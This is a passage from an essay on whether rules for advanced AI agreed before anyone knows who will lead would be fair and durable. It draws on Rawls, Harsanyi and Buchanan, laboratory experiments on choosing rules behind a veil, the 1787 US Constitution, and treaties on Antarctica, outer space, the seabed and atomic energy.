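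Insurance of this kind also depends on parties taking turns in office. Each government tolerates the court partly because it may need the court later. If an AI race gave the winner a decisive strategic advantage, the winner would not expect to lose power and would have no further use for insurance. The theory fits domestic rules on AI better, since a president who must leave office in a few years has reason to limit what any president can do with AI.

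### What the sceptics expect of AI

Sceptics expect the leaders in AI to put off binding rules, to accept only those that suit them, and to leave weaker countries out of the talks. Some proposals already favour the leaders. In the draft treaty against superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, the US and China would be the first members of the governing council, and other states might join if they had significant power or leverage over AI development. MacAskill expected the US to have the final say at the convention he proposed. These proposals are evidence only of what their supporters think the leaders would accept, and the leaders might insist on more.

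Delay by a leader would be weak evidence for the sceptics, because a leader may also want to wait in Forethought's model, and a cautious government may wait simply to get better information. Terms that favoured the leader would not prove much either, because a stronger party can expect better terms even when the outcome is uncertain.

Sceptics also need to measure power before they see the result. If they count anyone who gets good terms as powerful, no outcome can contradict them. Slovakia, for example, had a third of Czechoslovakia's population but got half of the judges on the federal constitutional court. Its ability to leave the federation may explain this.

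The sceptics' case would be weaker if outsiders with nothing to offer or withhold got a real vote, or if a country or company that was well ahead, and expected to stay ahead, accepted a rule that mainly limited itself. The second example would count for less if the leader feared that a race might kill everyone, since it could then accept limits out of self-interest.

Separating the effect of uncertainty from that of power requires comparing leaders who are equally strong today but differ in how sure they are of staying strong. The insurance theory predicts that the less confident leaders will accept more limits on their power. If they do not, the sceptics have the better explanation.

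## Whether people choose fairer rules when their position is hidden

Experimenters can easily test whether hiding people's positions changes the rules they choose, by telling some people which position they will hold and keeping it from others. A similar comparison between governments is difficult, because it is hard to find ones that are equally strong and differ only in how sure they are of staying strong. Even in an experiment, it is less clear which rules would count as fairer, because Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchanan expected different choices from people who don't know their position.

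### What each theory predicts

Suppose two rivals must choose between two rules before one of them wins a contest. Rule X gives the winner 90 units and the loser 10. Rule Y gives each of them 45, which is 10 fewer units in total.

Harsanyi's chooser has an even chance of being either person and picks the rule with the higher average welfare. If every unit is worth the same to him, he picks X, which gives 50 on average. If he has logarithmic utility, X has a certainty equivalent of only 30, and he picks Y. Rawls's chooser does not know the odds, so he compares the lowest payoff under each rule. He picks Y because its lowest payoff is 45 and X's is 10, and he would still pick Y if X gave the winner a million.

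Harsanyi and Rawls can therefore recommend the same rule for different reasons. But they disagree about a rule Z that gives the winner 100 and the loser 40. With logarithmic utility, Harsanyi's chooser values Z at 63 and prefers it to Y. Rawls's chooser still prefers Y because the loser gets 5 units more under Y than under Z.

Buchanan considered a rule fair if everyone accepts it without being able to tell who will win. He therefore did not rank X and Y, since two gamblers might settle on X and two cautious people on Y. People can also look for a rule better than either. If the winner under X must pay the loser 40, each ends up with 50, and both prefer that to Y. This rule is worth having only if the winner will actually pay.

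Self-interest affects the choice again when one of the rivals expects to win. Someone with logarithmic utility and a 90% chance of winning values X at 72 units, so she picks X, even though she is as risk-averse as before. Her rival values X at about 12 units and prefers Y. In this example, anyone with logarithmic utility prefers X once their chance of winning passes about 68%, so rivals can disagree about the rule while the result is still quite uncertain.

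### Groups that chose how to share income

Rawls predicted that people in the original position would unanimously choose his difference principle, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested this prediction in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) reported 98 experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

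In the basic version, five students learned about four ways to distribute income. They could maximise the lowest income, as Rawls recommended, or the average income, which is close to Harsanyi's principle. They could also maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or while limiting the range of incomes. They usually talked for about 25 minutes and then voted by secret ballot. If they agreed unanimously, the experimenters picked a set of payments that fitted their principle and gave each student one of the payments at random. If they could not agree, the experimenters picked both the set and each student's payment at random.

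Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The seven that failed were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly ended discussion after five minutes. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three-quarters chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, ten chose the highest average income alone, and one chose Rawls's principle. In North America the minimum averaged between $10,300 and $11,300 a year in the experiment's imaginary incomes, just above a poverty line of $10,000. In Poland it averaged nearly $20,000.

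The students worried that people would go hungry, but also that a high minimum would weaken the incentive to work. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who compared this kind of choice to fire insurance. People insure a house to rule out a calamity, but they would not give up every other gain to make the worst outcome slightly better. Someone who thinks this way would prefer rule Z to rule Y.

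The experiments count against Rawls's prediction and give Harsanyi only partial support. They best fit Buchanan's more modest claim that people who do not know their positions can reach agreement. But every group that chose a principle did so without knowing who would get which income, so the results cannot show whether people who knew their positions would have chosen differently.

### Voting rules before and after people know their interests

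Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote*, compared the rules that the same people chose when their position was hidden and when they knew it. They recruited 150 participants in Mannheim, mostly students, and put them in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, a group had to decide whether to carry out a project that would benefit some members and hurt others. In one version, each member was equally likely to lose €3, lose €1, gain €1 or gain €3 if the project went ahead.

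Before deciding on the project, each member chose between two decision rules, and a computer applied one randomly selected member's choice. Members chose a rule before learning their stakes in the first 12 rounds and after learning them in the last six. The table shows what a member can expect under three of the rules if all members vote for whatever pays them.

| Member's stake | Majority vote | Coin toss | No project |
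|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | €0.50 | €0 | €0 |
| Gain of €3 | €2.25 | €1.50 | €0 |
| Gain of €1 | €0.75 | €0.50 | €0 |
| Loss of €1 | −€0.25 | −€0.50 | €0 |
| Loss of €3 | −€0.75 | −€1.50 | €0 |

A member who does not know his stake in a project does best with a majority vote. Once he learns that he would lose from the project, he does best if the group cannot carry it out.

Participants' choices largely matched the predictions in the table. In the 2016 version of the paper, Hoffmann and Renes reported that 88% preferred a majority vote to no project when they did not know their stakes. After learning their stakes, people who stood to lose mostly chose no project, and narrow self-interest predicted choices better than any concern for fairness did. The rounds with known stakes always came last, so practice might explain part of the change, though Hoffmann and Renes saw no sign that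 the order mattered.

Even people who knew their stakes could agree on majority voting when the alternative was a coin toss. This is because a member who would lose €3 from the project expects to lose half as much under a majority vote as under a coin toss, as the table shows. People who know their interests may still accept a fair rule if none of them can count on getting their way without one. A developer that is sure of winning an AI race is more like the member who can choose to have no project.

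The fourth rule had members report their stakes and then pay or receive money depending on the reports. In theory it works slightly better than majority voting, but members misreported their stakes, and majority voting was worth more to the group (€1.34 versus €1.18). Most participants in this version preferred majority voting even when they did not know their stakes. They had several rounds to learn how the rules worked, which people writing rules for advanced AI will not have.

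Evidence also suggests that people can choose fair rules without a veil. In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, Engelmann and Grüner (2017) told the members of five-person groups their stakes and then asked how many votes the group should need to approve a project. A selfish member should ask for one vote if they gain from the project and five if they lose from it, but many participants asked for two, three or four. When a few members stood to lose heavily, a substantial share of participants wanted to require more than a simple majority, which protects such a minority.

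The same participants mostly voted selfishly on the project itself. Engelmann and Grüner suggested that being asked to choose a rule makes people feel they should do the right thing. Their participants may also seem fairer than those in Mannheim because they could choose a compromise, whereas Hoffmann and Renes offered only two rules at a time.

A veil also doesn't make people better at choosing rules. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues had participants choose voting rules before learning their own stakes. The best rule depended on how gains and losses were spread, much as the best threshold in Rae's committee depends on how much an unwanted change hurts. Engelmann and colleagues calculated that the chosen rules would capture only 63% of the possible gains. A small group of participants caused much of the shortfall.

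### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with 6,261 participants, on whether merely imagining a veil changes people's choices. Some participants first considered what they would want if they could turn out to be any of the people affected by a dilemma. When they then judged the same dilemma without the veil, they chose whatever did the most good overall more often than participants who had not done the exercise. In one experiment, they were also more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities. These results are closer to Harsanyi's prediction than to Rawls's.

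Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) got a result closer to Rawls's conclusion in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. The team, mainly from DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant was in a group of four whose members harvested trees in separate fields. Some fields had many more trees than others, and a bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus. The other three members were computer programs, but participants believed the others were people in every study except the fourth.

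Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to choose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping their group harvest trees. The assistant could either help the members with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richest fields. Participants were randomly assigned to learn which field was theirs before or after choosing. They called not knowing one's field a veil of ignorance, but in Buchanan's terms it was a veil of uncertainty.

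The table gives odds ratios, which compare participants who chose before learning their field with those who already knew it. An odds ratio of 2.6, for example, is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 72% in the share of people making a particular choice. The last column covers only people who later had a selfish reason to change their minds.

| Study | Participants | Design | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off | Odds of keeping to the first choice |
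|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written version | 9.3 times higher | 8.6 times higher |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the first study | 2.6 times higher | 3.8 times higher |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time computer game | 2.2 times higher | 3.3 times higher |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 times higher | No clear difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles had only the labels "A" and "B" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

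The first estimate is 9.3, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. The two large studies give more reliable estimates, and in them hiding people's positions somewhat more than doubled the odds that they would help the worst-off. In the fifth study, participants saw charts of how each principle would divide the harvest but no description in words, and the effect was no longer clear. That study was too small to show that the effect had disappeared, but the wording of a principle may matter a good deal.

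#### Why they chose it

When Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices in their own words, those who had chosen without knowing their field mentioned fairness or equality more often in four of the five studies. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a rough statistical measure. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political views for less than 3%. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that a veil makes people think about fairness rather than just making them cautious.

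Participants gave their reasons after choosing, so the percentages are weaker evidence of a fairness motive than they appear. Someone who chose to help the worst-off as insurance against ending up among them might well call the choice fair when asked. In the fourth study, people behind the veil still favoured the worst-off even though nobody else in the group could benefit, which insurance explains more easily than fairness does.

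#### Whether they kept to it

After the harvest, participants received a new field at random and said which principle they would want for another round. The informative cases are participants whose earlier choice had helped them but would now help somebody else. Among these participants in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Most people who had first chosen the largest harvest abandoned that principle when they moved to a poor field, whether they had chosen behind the veil (29% kept it) or had known their field (33%).

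Weidinger and colleagues took this as evidence that people stay committed to what they choose behind a veil. Some of the gap may instead come from differences in who made that choice. Suppose that of 100 people with poor fields, 30 always want to help the worst-off and 70 want whatever benefits them most. If they know their fields, all 100 choose to help the worst-off, but only 30 stand by that choice after moving to rich fields. Behind a veil, the same 30 choose it, and perhaps 25 of the others do so as insurance against having a poor field. The 30 are again the only ones who stand by it, but they are now about 55% of those who chose it. The veil has nearly doubled the rate without changing anybody's values. The real gap was larger than this, so differences in who made the choice may not explain all of it.

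The extra round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping to a principle. Even so, about a third of the people who had chosen, behind the veil, to help the worst-off dropped that principle as soon as it stopped helping them.

The second study repeated the first with a larger sample and a plan published in advance, and the effect was smaller but in the same direction. No independent team appears to have repeated the work. Participants in the four largest studies all lived in the United Kingdom. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say they want to test whether the results hold in other regions and cultures.

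### What a laboratory leaves out

The sums in these experiments were small. The harvesting bonus was at most £1.50, and participants in Mannheim earned about €9 on average. Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked students to think about lifetime incomes but admitted that their payments were far smaller. Small stakes make it cheap to be generous, so the experiments probably exaggerate how fair people are when they know their position, and how well they keep to a rule once it costs them money. Small stakes also give people little to fear, so the experiments may understate how much people behind a veil want protection from disaster.

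The experimenters also assigned positions by lottery, so nobody could claim to have earned a rich field. But a company that has spent years and billions of dollars getting ahead will feel entitled to its lead. Weidinger and colleagues suggested testing whether people choose differently when one member of the group owns the AI system.

Participants in a lottery also know that their chances are equal, while rivals in AI have to guess theirs. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that people's biases about risks with unknown probabilities affect what they choose behind a veil. Two governments that are equally uncertain about who will lead might therefore want different rules.

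Participants also did not have to make anyone obey the principle they chose, because the AI assistant followed it. In some of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, students earned money by correcting spelling mistakes in sociology texts, and the experimenters then taxed the high earners to pay the low earners. Nobody could refuse to pay, so students could choose a rule without wondering whether the richest member would honour it.

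Most of these experiments were about money or help with a task, though some of Huang, Greene and Bazerman's dilemmas were about who should live or die. The most important rules on advanced AI would be about power, such as whether anyone may use it to take over a government. Rawls's first principle, as quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, gives everyone equal basic liberties, and his rule about helping the least advantaged comes after it. People might be much less willing to risk their liberty than a few pounds. If so, a veil would do more to make rules about power fair than it does for rules about money, but nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to risk their liberty.

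### People outside the veil

A veil of uncertainty makes people consider only the positions they might hold themselves. Suppose two contenders in an AI race choose between two rules. One gives the winner 55 units, the losing contender 44 and an outsider 1. The other gives all three 33. With even odds and logarithmic utility, each contender values the unequal rule at about 49 units and prefers it. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the three would value the unequal rule at about 13 units and choose the equal one. Both contenders therefore choose a rule that leaves the outsider with almost nothing, even though neither knows who will win.

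Most countries are outsiders in this sense, and so is everyone not yet born.

Rawls could reply that his imaginary choosers don't know whether they are contenders, or even which generation they belong to. Not knowing their generation doesn't fully protect future people, because the choosers all live at the same time. Whatever earlier generations saved for them is already settled, so selfish choosers could decide to save nothing for later ones. Rawls first dealt with this by assuming the choosers care about their descendants. He later had them choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Both answers give a standard for judging a deal between the contenders, but no selfish reason for the contenders to meet it.

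Contenders do have a reason to protect outsiders when a loser would end up in much the same position as an outsider. Each might then want a rule that protects anyone who does not control the most capable AI, for instance by forbidding its use to imprison people without trial. A rule that splits future resources between the US and China gives outsiders no such protection. Vermeule's point about laws that single people out also applies, because contenders who can name themselves in a rule can protect each other against losing without protecting anyone else.

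Another reply is that people care about others more than the theory assumes. Engelmann and Grüner's participants often protected a minority even though they already knew they did not belong to it. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch found in 2010 that people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves. These results are evidence of concern for others, but protecting a fellow member of a small group costs a few euros, while sharing control of advanced AI with strangers could mean giving up far more.

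Giving outsiders a vote would deal with the problem more directly, but it would slow bargaining. It also works only for people who are alive. Future people would need trustees, who would never have to answer to them for giving away too much.

Finally, outsiders may still be better off with a deal that excludes them than with no deal, if the alternative is a single ruler or a war. They then have good reason not to block a deal merely because it is unfair. That reason is weaker if the contenders would otherwise have stayed evenly matched, because rivals often offer smaller countries money, technology or protection in return for their support, and two powers that have settled their differences have much less need to.

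## Whether rules agreed under uncertainty have lasted

Laboratory participants had to keep to a rule for one more round at most, and doing so required no sacrifice. Constitutions and treaties can bind people for decades, and some have required powerful states to give up a good deal, so they are a better test of whether rules last. They are also a much messier test, because uncertainty is not randomly assigned in real politics and historians must work out afterwards what each party could foresee.

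### Property and principle in Philadelphia

In 1787, delegates from twelve American states met in Philadelphia and wrote the US Constitution. The historian Charles Beard argued in 1913 that nearly all of them stood to profit from it personally. Many owned government bonds, for example, which a central government with the power to tax could repay. If Beard was right, the delegates could foresee their own positions well enough to bargain for their own interests. An essay in American Heritage objected that his book explained much about the men and forces behind the Constitution but very little about the document.

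McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1986), in *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues*, tested the idea statistically by estimating how well a delegate's property and his constituents' interests and ideology predicted his votes on particular motions. Slave ownership, by the delegate or his constituents, was among the factors that helped predict those votes.

The Convention recorded only how each state voted, as Dougherty and Heckelman (2009) explain in *Delegate Votes on 28 Motions at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787*. Researchers therefore have to infer how each delegate voted, and for a long time they all relied on the same 16 votes. Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, left out delegates who were absent and inferred the votes again from the original sources. They still found that personal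 interests mattered.

McGuire found in a later book, according to a review from the Independent Institute, that economic interests had more influence on specific clauses than on the overall design. *Voting for a founding* (2015) found that economic interests were powerful at the Convention, but that any particular interest counted only in certain debates. This is roughly what one would expect if the veil covered some rules and not others. A Virginia planter with more slaves than he needed could see that a ban on importing slaves would raise their price, but could not easily tell how a legislature with two chambers would affect it.

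### When the delegates changed sides

Jillson and Eubanks (1984), in *The Political Structure of Constitution Making*, took up Buchanan and Tullock's distinction between choosing how to organise a government and choosing its exact decision rules. They expected delegates to divide by principle over general questions, such as whether to have one president or several, and by interest over specific ones, such as how many seats each state would get. To test this, they applied factor analysis to the Convention's 569 recorded votes, which grouped states that tended to vote alike.

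| Dates | Main questions | Main division |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 9 June | How strong the national government should be | Middle Atlantic states against states to their north and south |
| 11 June to 16 July | How many seats each state should have | Large and fast-growing states against small ones |
| 17 July to 29 August | The president's powers, and who may hold office | Middle Atlantic states against states to their north and south |
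| 4 to 17 September | How to choose the president, and what the Senate may do | Small and northern states against large ones, with the South split |

In early June the Carolinas and Georgia were wary of a strong national government, but once they had lost that argument, they quickly joined Virginia and Pennsylvania in demanding seats in proportion to population. Their own populations were growing fast. Delaware and Maryland had supported a strong national government, but then fought the large states over who would control it.

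Jillson and Eubanks concluded that the delegates could be fairly detached about general principles because the debates gave them little idea how any principle would affect particular people, states or regions. This describes a veil of uncertainty without using the term. Their evidence is suggestive, but factor analysis shows only which states voted together, so Jillson and Eubanks had to infer the delegates' motives from the speeches.

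The coalition of New England and the Deep South is an awkward case for scholars who describe it as sharing a fear of concentrated power, because it also made one of the Convention's most openly self-interested trades. Its southern members won the right to go on importing slaves until 1808, and its northern members got a rule that let Congress regulate shipping and trade by simple majority.

Some rules that plainly favoured one side have lasted. The small states insisted on an equal vote in the Senate, and the large states eventually gave way. That rule is still in force, largely because the Constitution says no state can lose its equal vote without its consent. The clause protecting slave imports also ran its full term, and Congress banned the trade from the first day the clause allowed.

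The delegates were much less able to foresee how their method of choosing a president would work. Some feared that the Senate would make the final choice "nineteen times in twenty". The Convention gave that choice to the House of Representatives instead, which has made it only twice. The delegates had not allowed for organised parties, which produced a tie in the fourth election, and an amendment changed the method in 1804. Because the delegates were so uncertain about the rule's effects, they could not rig it in their own favour, but they also could not see its flaws.

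When the US Constitution was drafted, nearly a fifth of the population was enslaved, and no delegate had to fear being enslaved. Uncertainty about their own futures therefore gave the delegates no reason to protect enslaved people, and the Constitution was grossly unfair to them. Its settlement over slavery ended in a civil war.

### Why uncertainty might help states agree

A treaty is in one way closer to Buchanan's argument than the Philadelphia Convention was, because it generally binds only the states that accept it. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, asked why states agree on rules for some shared problems but not for others that look much the same.

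Young proposed a model he called institutional bargaining. In this model, states try to reach an agreement that all of them accept, but they do not know the full range of possible deals. They therefore spend part of their effort looking for arrangements that would benefit everyone, and less of it fighting over known gains. They also bargain behind a veil of uncertainty, which makes them more willing to accept fair terms. Young thought a deal could succeed only if it looked fair to all the main parties, and that efficiency alone would not persuade them.

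Uncertainty can also hinder agreement. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, points out that states often don't know how hard it will be to carry out a promise, so they are cautious and often sign treaties that change very little. Both accounts could be right, in which case uncertainty tends to produce treaties that are fair and require very little.

### Antarctica and outer space

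Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to. Nobody knew what lay under the ice or whether anyone could extract it. The treaty left the existing claims as they stood, barred new ones, banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and let its members inspect each other's stations, but it did not cover mining.

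Interest in Antarctic minerals grew in the 1970s, when oil prices rose. The members spent much of the next decade negotiating rules on mining, partly to have them in place before anybody found a deposit worth fighting over. In 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under supervision. Australia and France then turned against it, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining altogether. That year, members could for the first time call a conference to review the original treaty, but none did. From 2048, any voting member can ask for a conference to review the mining ban.

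The rule became stricter as people learned more, which is a better result than the sceptics would expect. But it has cost the members little, because nobody has shown that mining there would be profitable, and the main uncertainty remains. The ban would get its first hard test if a company found a rich deposit that only one country could reach.

The Antarctic Treaty was also fairer to its members than to other countries. In the 1980s Malaysia complained at the United Nations that a small club of states was running the continent.

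When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, either could still have won the race to put a man on the Moon. The treaty, which many other countries also signed, barred states from claiming the Moon or any other part of space as territory and from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. American astronauts landed first, two years later, and planted a flag, which Congress declared by law was not a territorial claim.

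The United States kept the rule against claiming the Moon after it won the race to land there. Advocates of early agreement hope for this outcome, though a claim in 1969 would have brought the United States little benefit and caused a dispute.

The negotiators had not settled whether a company that digs up ice or metal on the Moon would own it. In 1979 a further treaty declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but few countries ratified it, and none of them were leading space powers. The United States passed a law in 2015 giving its citizens ownership of whatever they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. About sixty countries, but not Russia or China, have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which state that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory.

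The Outer Space Treaty's ban on claiming territory still stands, but the treaty doesn't say whether countries may own what they mine, and several of the countries that hope to mine have interpreted that gap in their own favor. The clear prohibition on exclusive claims that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose would probably have been easier to agree on in 1967, when nobody had a space mining industry to protect, though few negotiators then had much reason to think about mining.

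### The seabed and the atomic bomb

By the 1970s many people expected companies to start mining the deep ocean floor for lumps of ore containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Nobody knew when this would become profitable, but it was already clear that only a few rich countries had the technology.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave an international authority control of seabed mining and its own mining company. Private miners would have to make their technology available to that company on commercial terms, and limits on output would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Poor countries had most of the votes and liked these terms. The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign it.

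By the early 1990s the convention was about to take effect with almost no industrial states as members, so the authority would have had little money and few miners to regulate. Hopes of early profits had also faded. In 1994 governments agreed to drop the compulsory transfer of technology and the limits on output, and gave industrial states more power to block the authority's decisions. Most of those states then joined. The United States still has not joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

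The fate of the 1982 seabed rules supports the sceptics. The rules offered more to countries with no chance of winning than the Antarctic or space treaties did, and powerful states had them rewritten. The case is weaker evidence against Buchanan, because his argument requires everybody's consent and real doubt about who will gain, and the seabed negotiators had neither.

The Baruch Plan is an even clearer case of bargaining without a veil. In June 1946, less than a year after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with the uranium mines. No state could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working.

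The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. The two sides never settled this difference, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

In 1946 everybody knew that the United States was ahead in atomic weapons. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own work while the United States still held the only bombs and knew how to make more. The plan's failure fits the claim that agreement gets harder once somebody has won, but it isn't strong evidence, since Stalin was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in Soviet mines and factories under any circumstances.

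The plan also slightly weakens the sceptics' case, because the United States offered to give up its monopoly. American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last, with estimates ranging from a few years to about twenty. A leader that expects to be overtaken has a reason to accept limits, much as the insurance theory predicts for a party that expects to lose office.

### Why states choose short terms

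Because four famous treaties can illustrate an argument but not test it, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of treaties. She asked what states do when events outside their control could change how much each of them gains.

Suppose a treaty brings a state 10 units a year for five years. After that, a shock will leave it either still gaining 10 or losing 20 a year, with equal probability. A twenty-year treaty that the state cannot leave is worth 50 for the first five years and minus 75 on average for the other fifteen, so the state refuses to sign. A five-year treaty is worth the full 50, less the resources used to negotiate the next one. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos predicted that states would set an end date more often when they face more uncertainty or dislike risk more, and less often when doing so is burdensome. Her random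 sample of agreements supported all these predictions.

Her *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) describes a later version of the data, which covers 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team judged the problems the states faced, including how uncertain the future was, and a separate team recorded the terms, so that neither judgement could influence the other. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book, reports that the typical agreement has an end date, as do over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones.

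Her best example is the 1962 coffee agreement, in which exporting and importing countries set export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. The members changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. This looks like Buchanan's island, where a contract survives a change in the parties' relative strength because they adjust its terms.

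Koremenos thinks the coffee agreements had served their purpose by the time they ended, because prices had recovered, Latin American economies had diversified and the United States had won the Cold War. This view is generous, since the quotas collapsed in 1989 when members could not agree on new ones, coffee prices fell steeply, and many growers would not have said their problems were solved.

A temporary agreement can also become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

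These findings fit poorly with Brennan and Buchanan's expectation that people would agree on fair rules more easily if the rules would last. States that are unsure of the future mostly avoid lasting commitments. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. Permanent terms may make bargaining easier by thickening the veil of uncertainty, but states also fight harder over terms they must live with for longer. The comparison does not show which effect is larger for any given treaty, because states may choose permanent terms for subjects that are already hard to negotiate.

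Koremenos also counts an agreement as highly uncertain if shocks might change who gains from it or if nobody knows how it will work in practice. Only doubt about who will gain gives states Buchanan's reason to be fair, while doubt about how a rule will work is a reason to wait or experiment. Her measure combines the two, so it can't show which of them leads states to prefer short terms.

### How long constitutions live

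Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton collected historical data on national constitutions for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and found that only half last more than nineteen years, the lifespan Jefferson recommended.

Wars and political crises often end constitutions, but Elkins and colleagues found that design can reduce the risk substantially. Constitutions tend to last longer if they are flexible (people can adapt them to new conditions), inclusive (many groups have a part in them) and specific (they cover many subjects in detail). The US Constitution is an exception, because it has outlived almost every other constitution in the data even though it is short and hard to amend, and 55 men wrote it behind closed doors.

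None of these features measures how uncertain the founders were about their own future positions, so the findings do not test the veil directly. They do fit poorly with Brennan and Buchanan's case for general and permanent rules, since the constitutions that survive are more often detailed and easy to change. Generality and permanence may therefore help people agree on a constitution without helping it last. A likely explanation is that a detailed constitution gives more groups a clause worth defending, and that easy amendment lets people change a clause that hurts them without replacing the whole constitution.

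A more direct test would compare constitutions written before a country's first free election with those written after it, when everyone knew which parties were strong. Hungary and Egypt are one such pair. Hungary's negotiators created a strong constitutional court in 1989, before the first free election. The court kept its powers for about twenty years and lost many of them after 2010, when one party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament and wrote a new constitution.

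In early 2011, Egyptians were unusually uncertain about who would hold power, but they held elections before writing a permanent constitution. Islamist parties won about 70% of the seats in the lower house. An Islamist-dominated assembly then wrote the 2012 constitution, after most of its secular and Christian members had walked out. The army suspended the constitution about six months after it took effect.

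The difference is in the direction that Buchanan's argument predicts, but two countries prove little, and Egypt's army might have overthrown any constitution.

### Did the lasting rules ask for anything?

A rule may last because nobody has much reason to break it. Koremenos notes that the United States may be willing to ratify a permanent treaty when the terms are so vague that the country has to change very little. She thinks the temporary coffee agreements arguably committed their members to more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination does.

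Differences in how much treaties require can distort any comparison of survival rates. Suppose states sign 20 treaties under a thick veil, of which 15 require nothing and 5 are hard to keep, and another 20 under a thin veil, of which 5 require nothing and 15 are hard to keep. If every treaty that requires nothing survives, along with one in five of the others, then 16 of the first group survive and only 8 of the second. Uncertainty would seem to double the survival rate, even though treaties that are hard to keep are equally likely to last in both groups. Survival also doesn't show that a treaty has any effect, which is the question researchers have turned to after studying how international rules form, according to a survey by Levy, Young and Zürn.

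Failed negotiations also distort the record. People remember the Baruch Plan because it concerned the atomic bomb, but most failed talks leave no treaty that a researcher could randomly select. A sample of signed agreements therefore can't show how often uncertainty prevented states from agreeing.

The table sets what the parties could foresee beside what the rule has asked of those best placed to resist it.

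| Rule | Could the parties tell who would gain? | What it asked of the strongest parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes in the US Senate, 1787 | Yes | A large share of power | Still in force |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | The American monopoly of the bomb | Never adopted |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Hardly | Little so far | In force, with a later ban on mining |
| Coffee quotas, 1962 | Only for a few years ahead | Part of Brazil's market share | Renegotiated three times, ended in 1989 |
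| No territorial claims in space, 1967 | Only in part | Little so far | In force, with a dispute over resources |
| Seabed mining rules, 1982 | Largely | Technology and a share of future profits | Rewritten in 1994 |

Of all permanent rules, states agreed on those for Antarctica and space with the least idea of who would gain. These rules have also required the least sacrifice from the strongest states. Nobody can tell from these cases whether the rules have lasted because of the uncertainty or because the sacrifice was small. Most proposed AI treaties would require far more sacrifice from the leading states than either set of rules has.

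Equal votes in the Senate have greatly disadvantaged the large states for more than two centuries, and uncertainty does little to explain why the rule has lasted. A large state cannot take away the small states' votes or lawfully leave the Union on its own. The United States, by contrast, was free to stay out of the seabed convention and did. Brazil could have left the coffee agreements, but it accepted smaller quotas because a collapse in the price would have hurt it too.

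## How much is still unknown about who will hold advanced AI

Rivals in AI can already see who has the best models and the most chips, so they face a thinner veil of uncertainty than the countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty did. But they still do not know who will lead when AI matters most, or how much leading will be worth.

### Why the argument needs both kinds of doubt

The case for early rules holds only if the winner is still uncertain and the gains from winning might be enormous. A company that is sure of winning has no loss to insure against, and a rule for sharing the gains is not worth negotiating if everyone knows that the leader will gain only a few months of extra sales.

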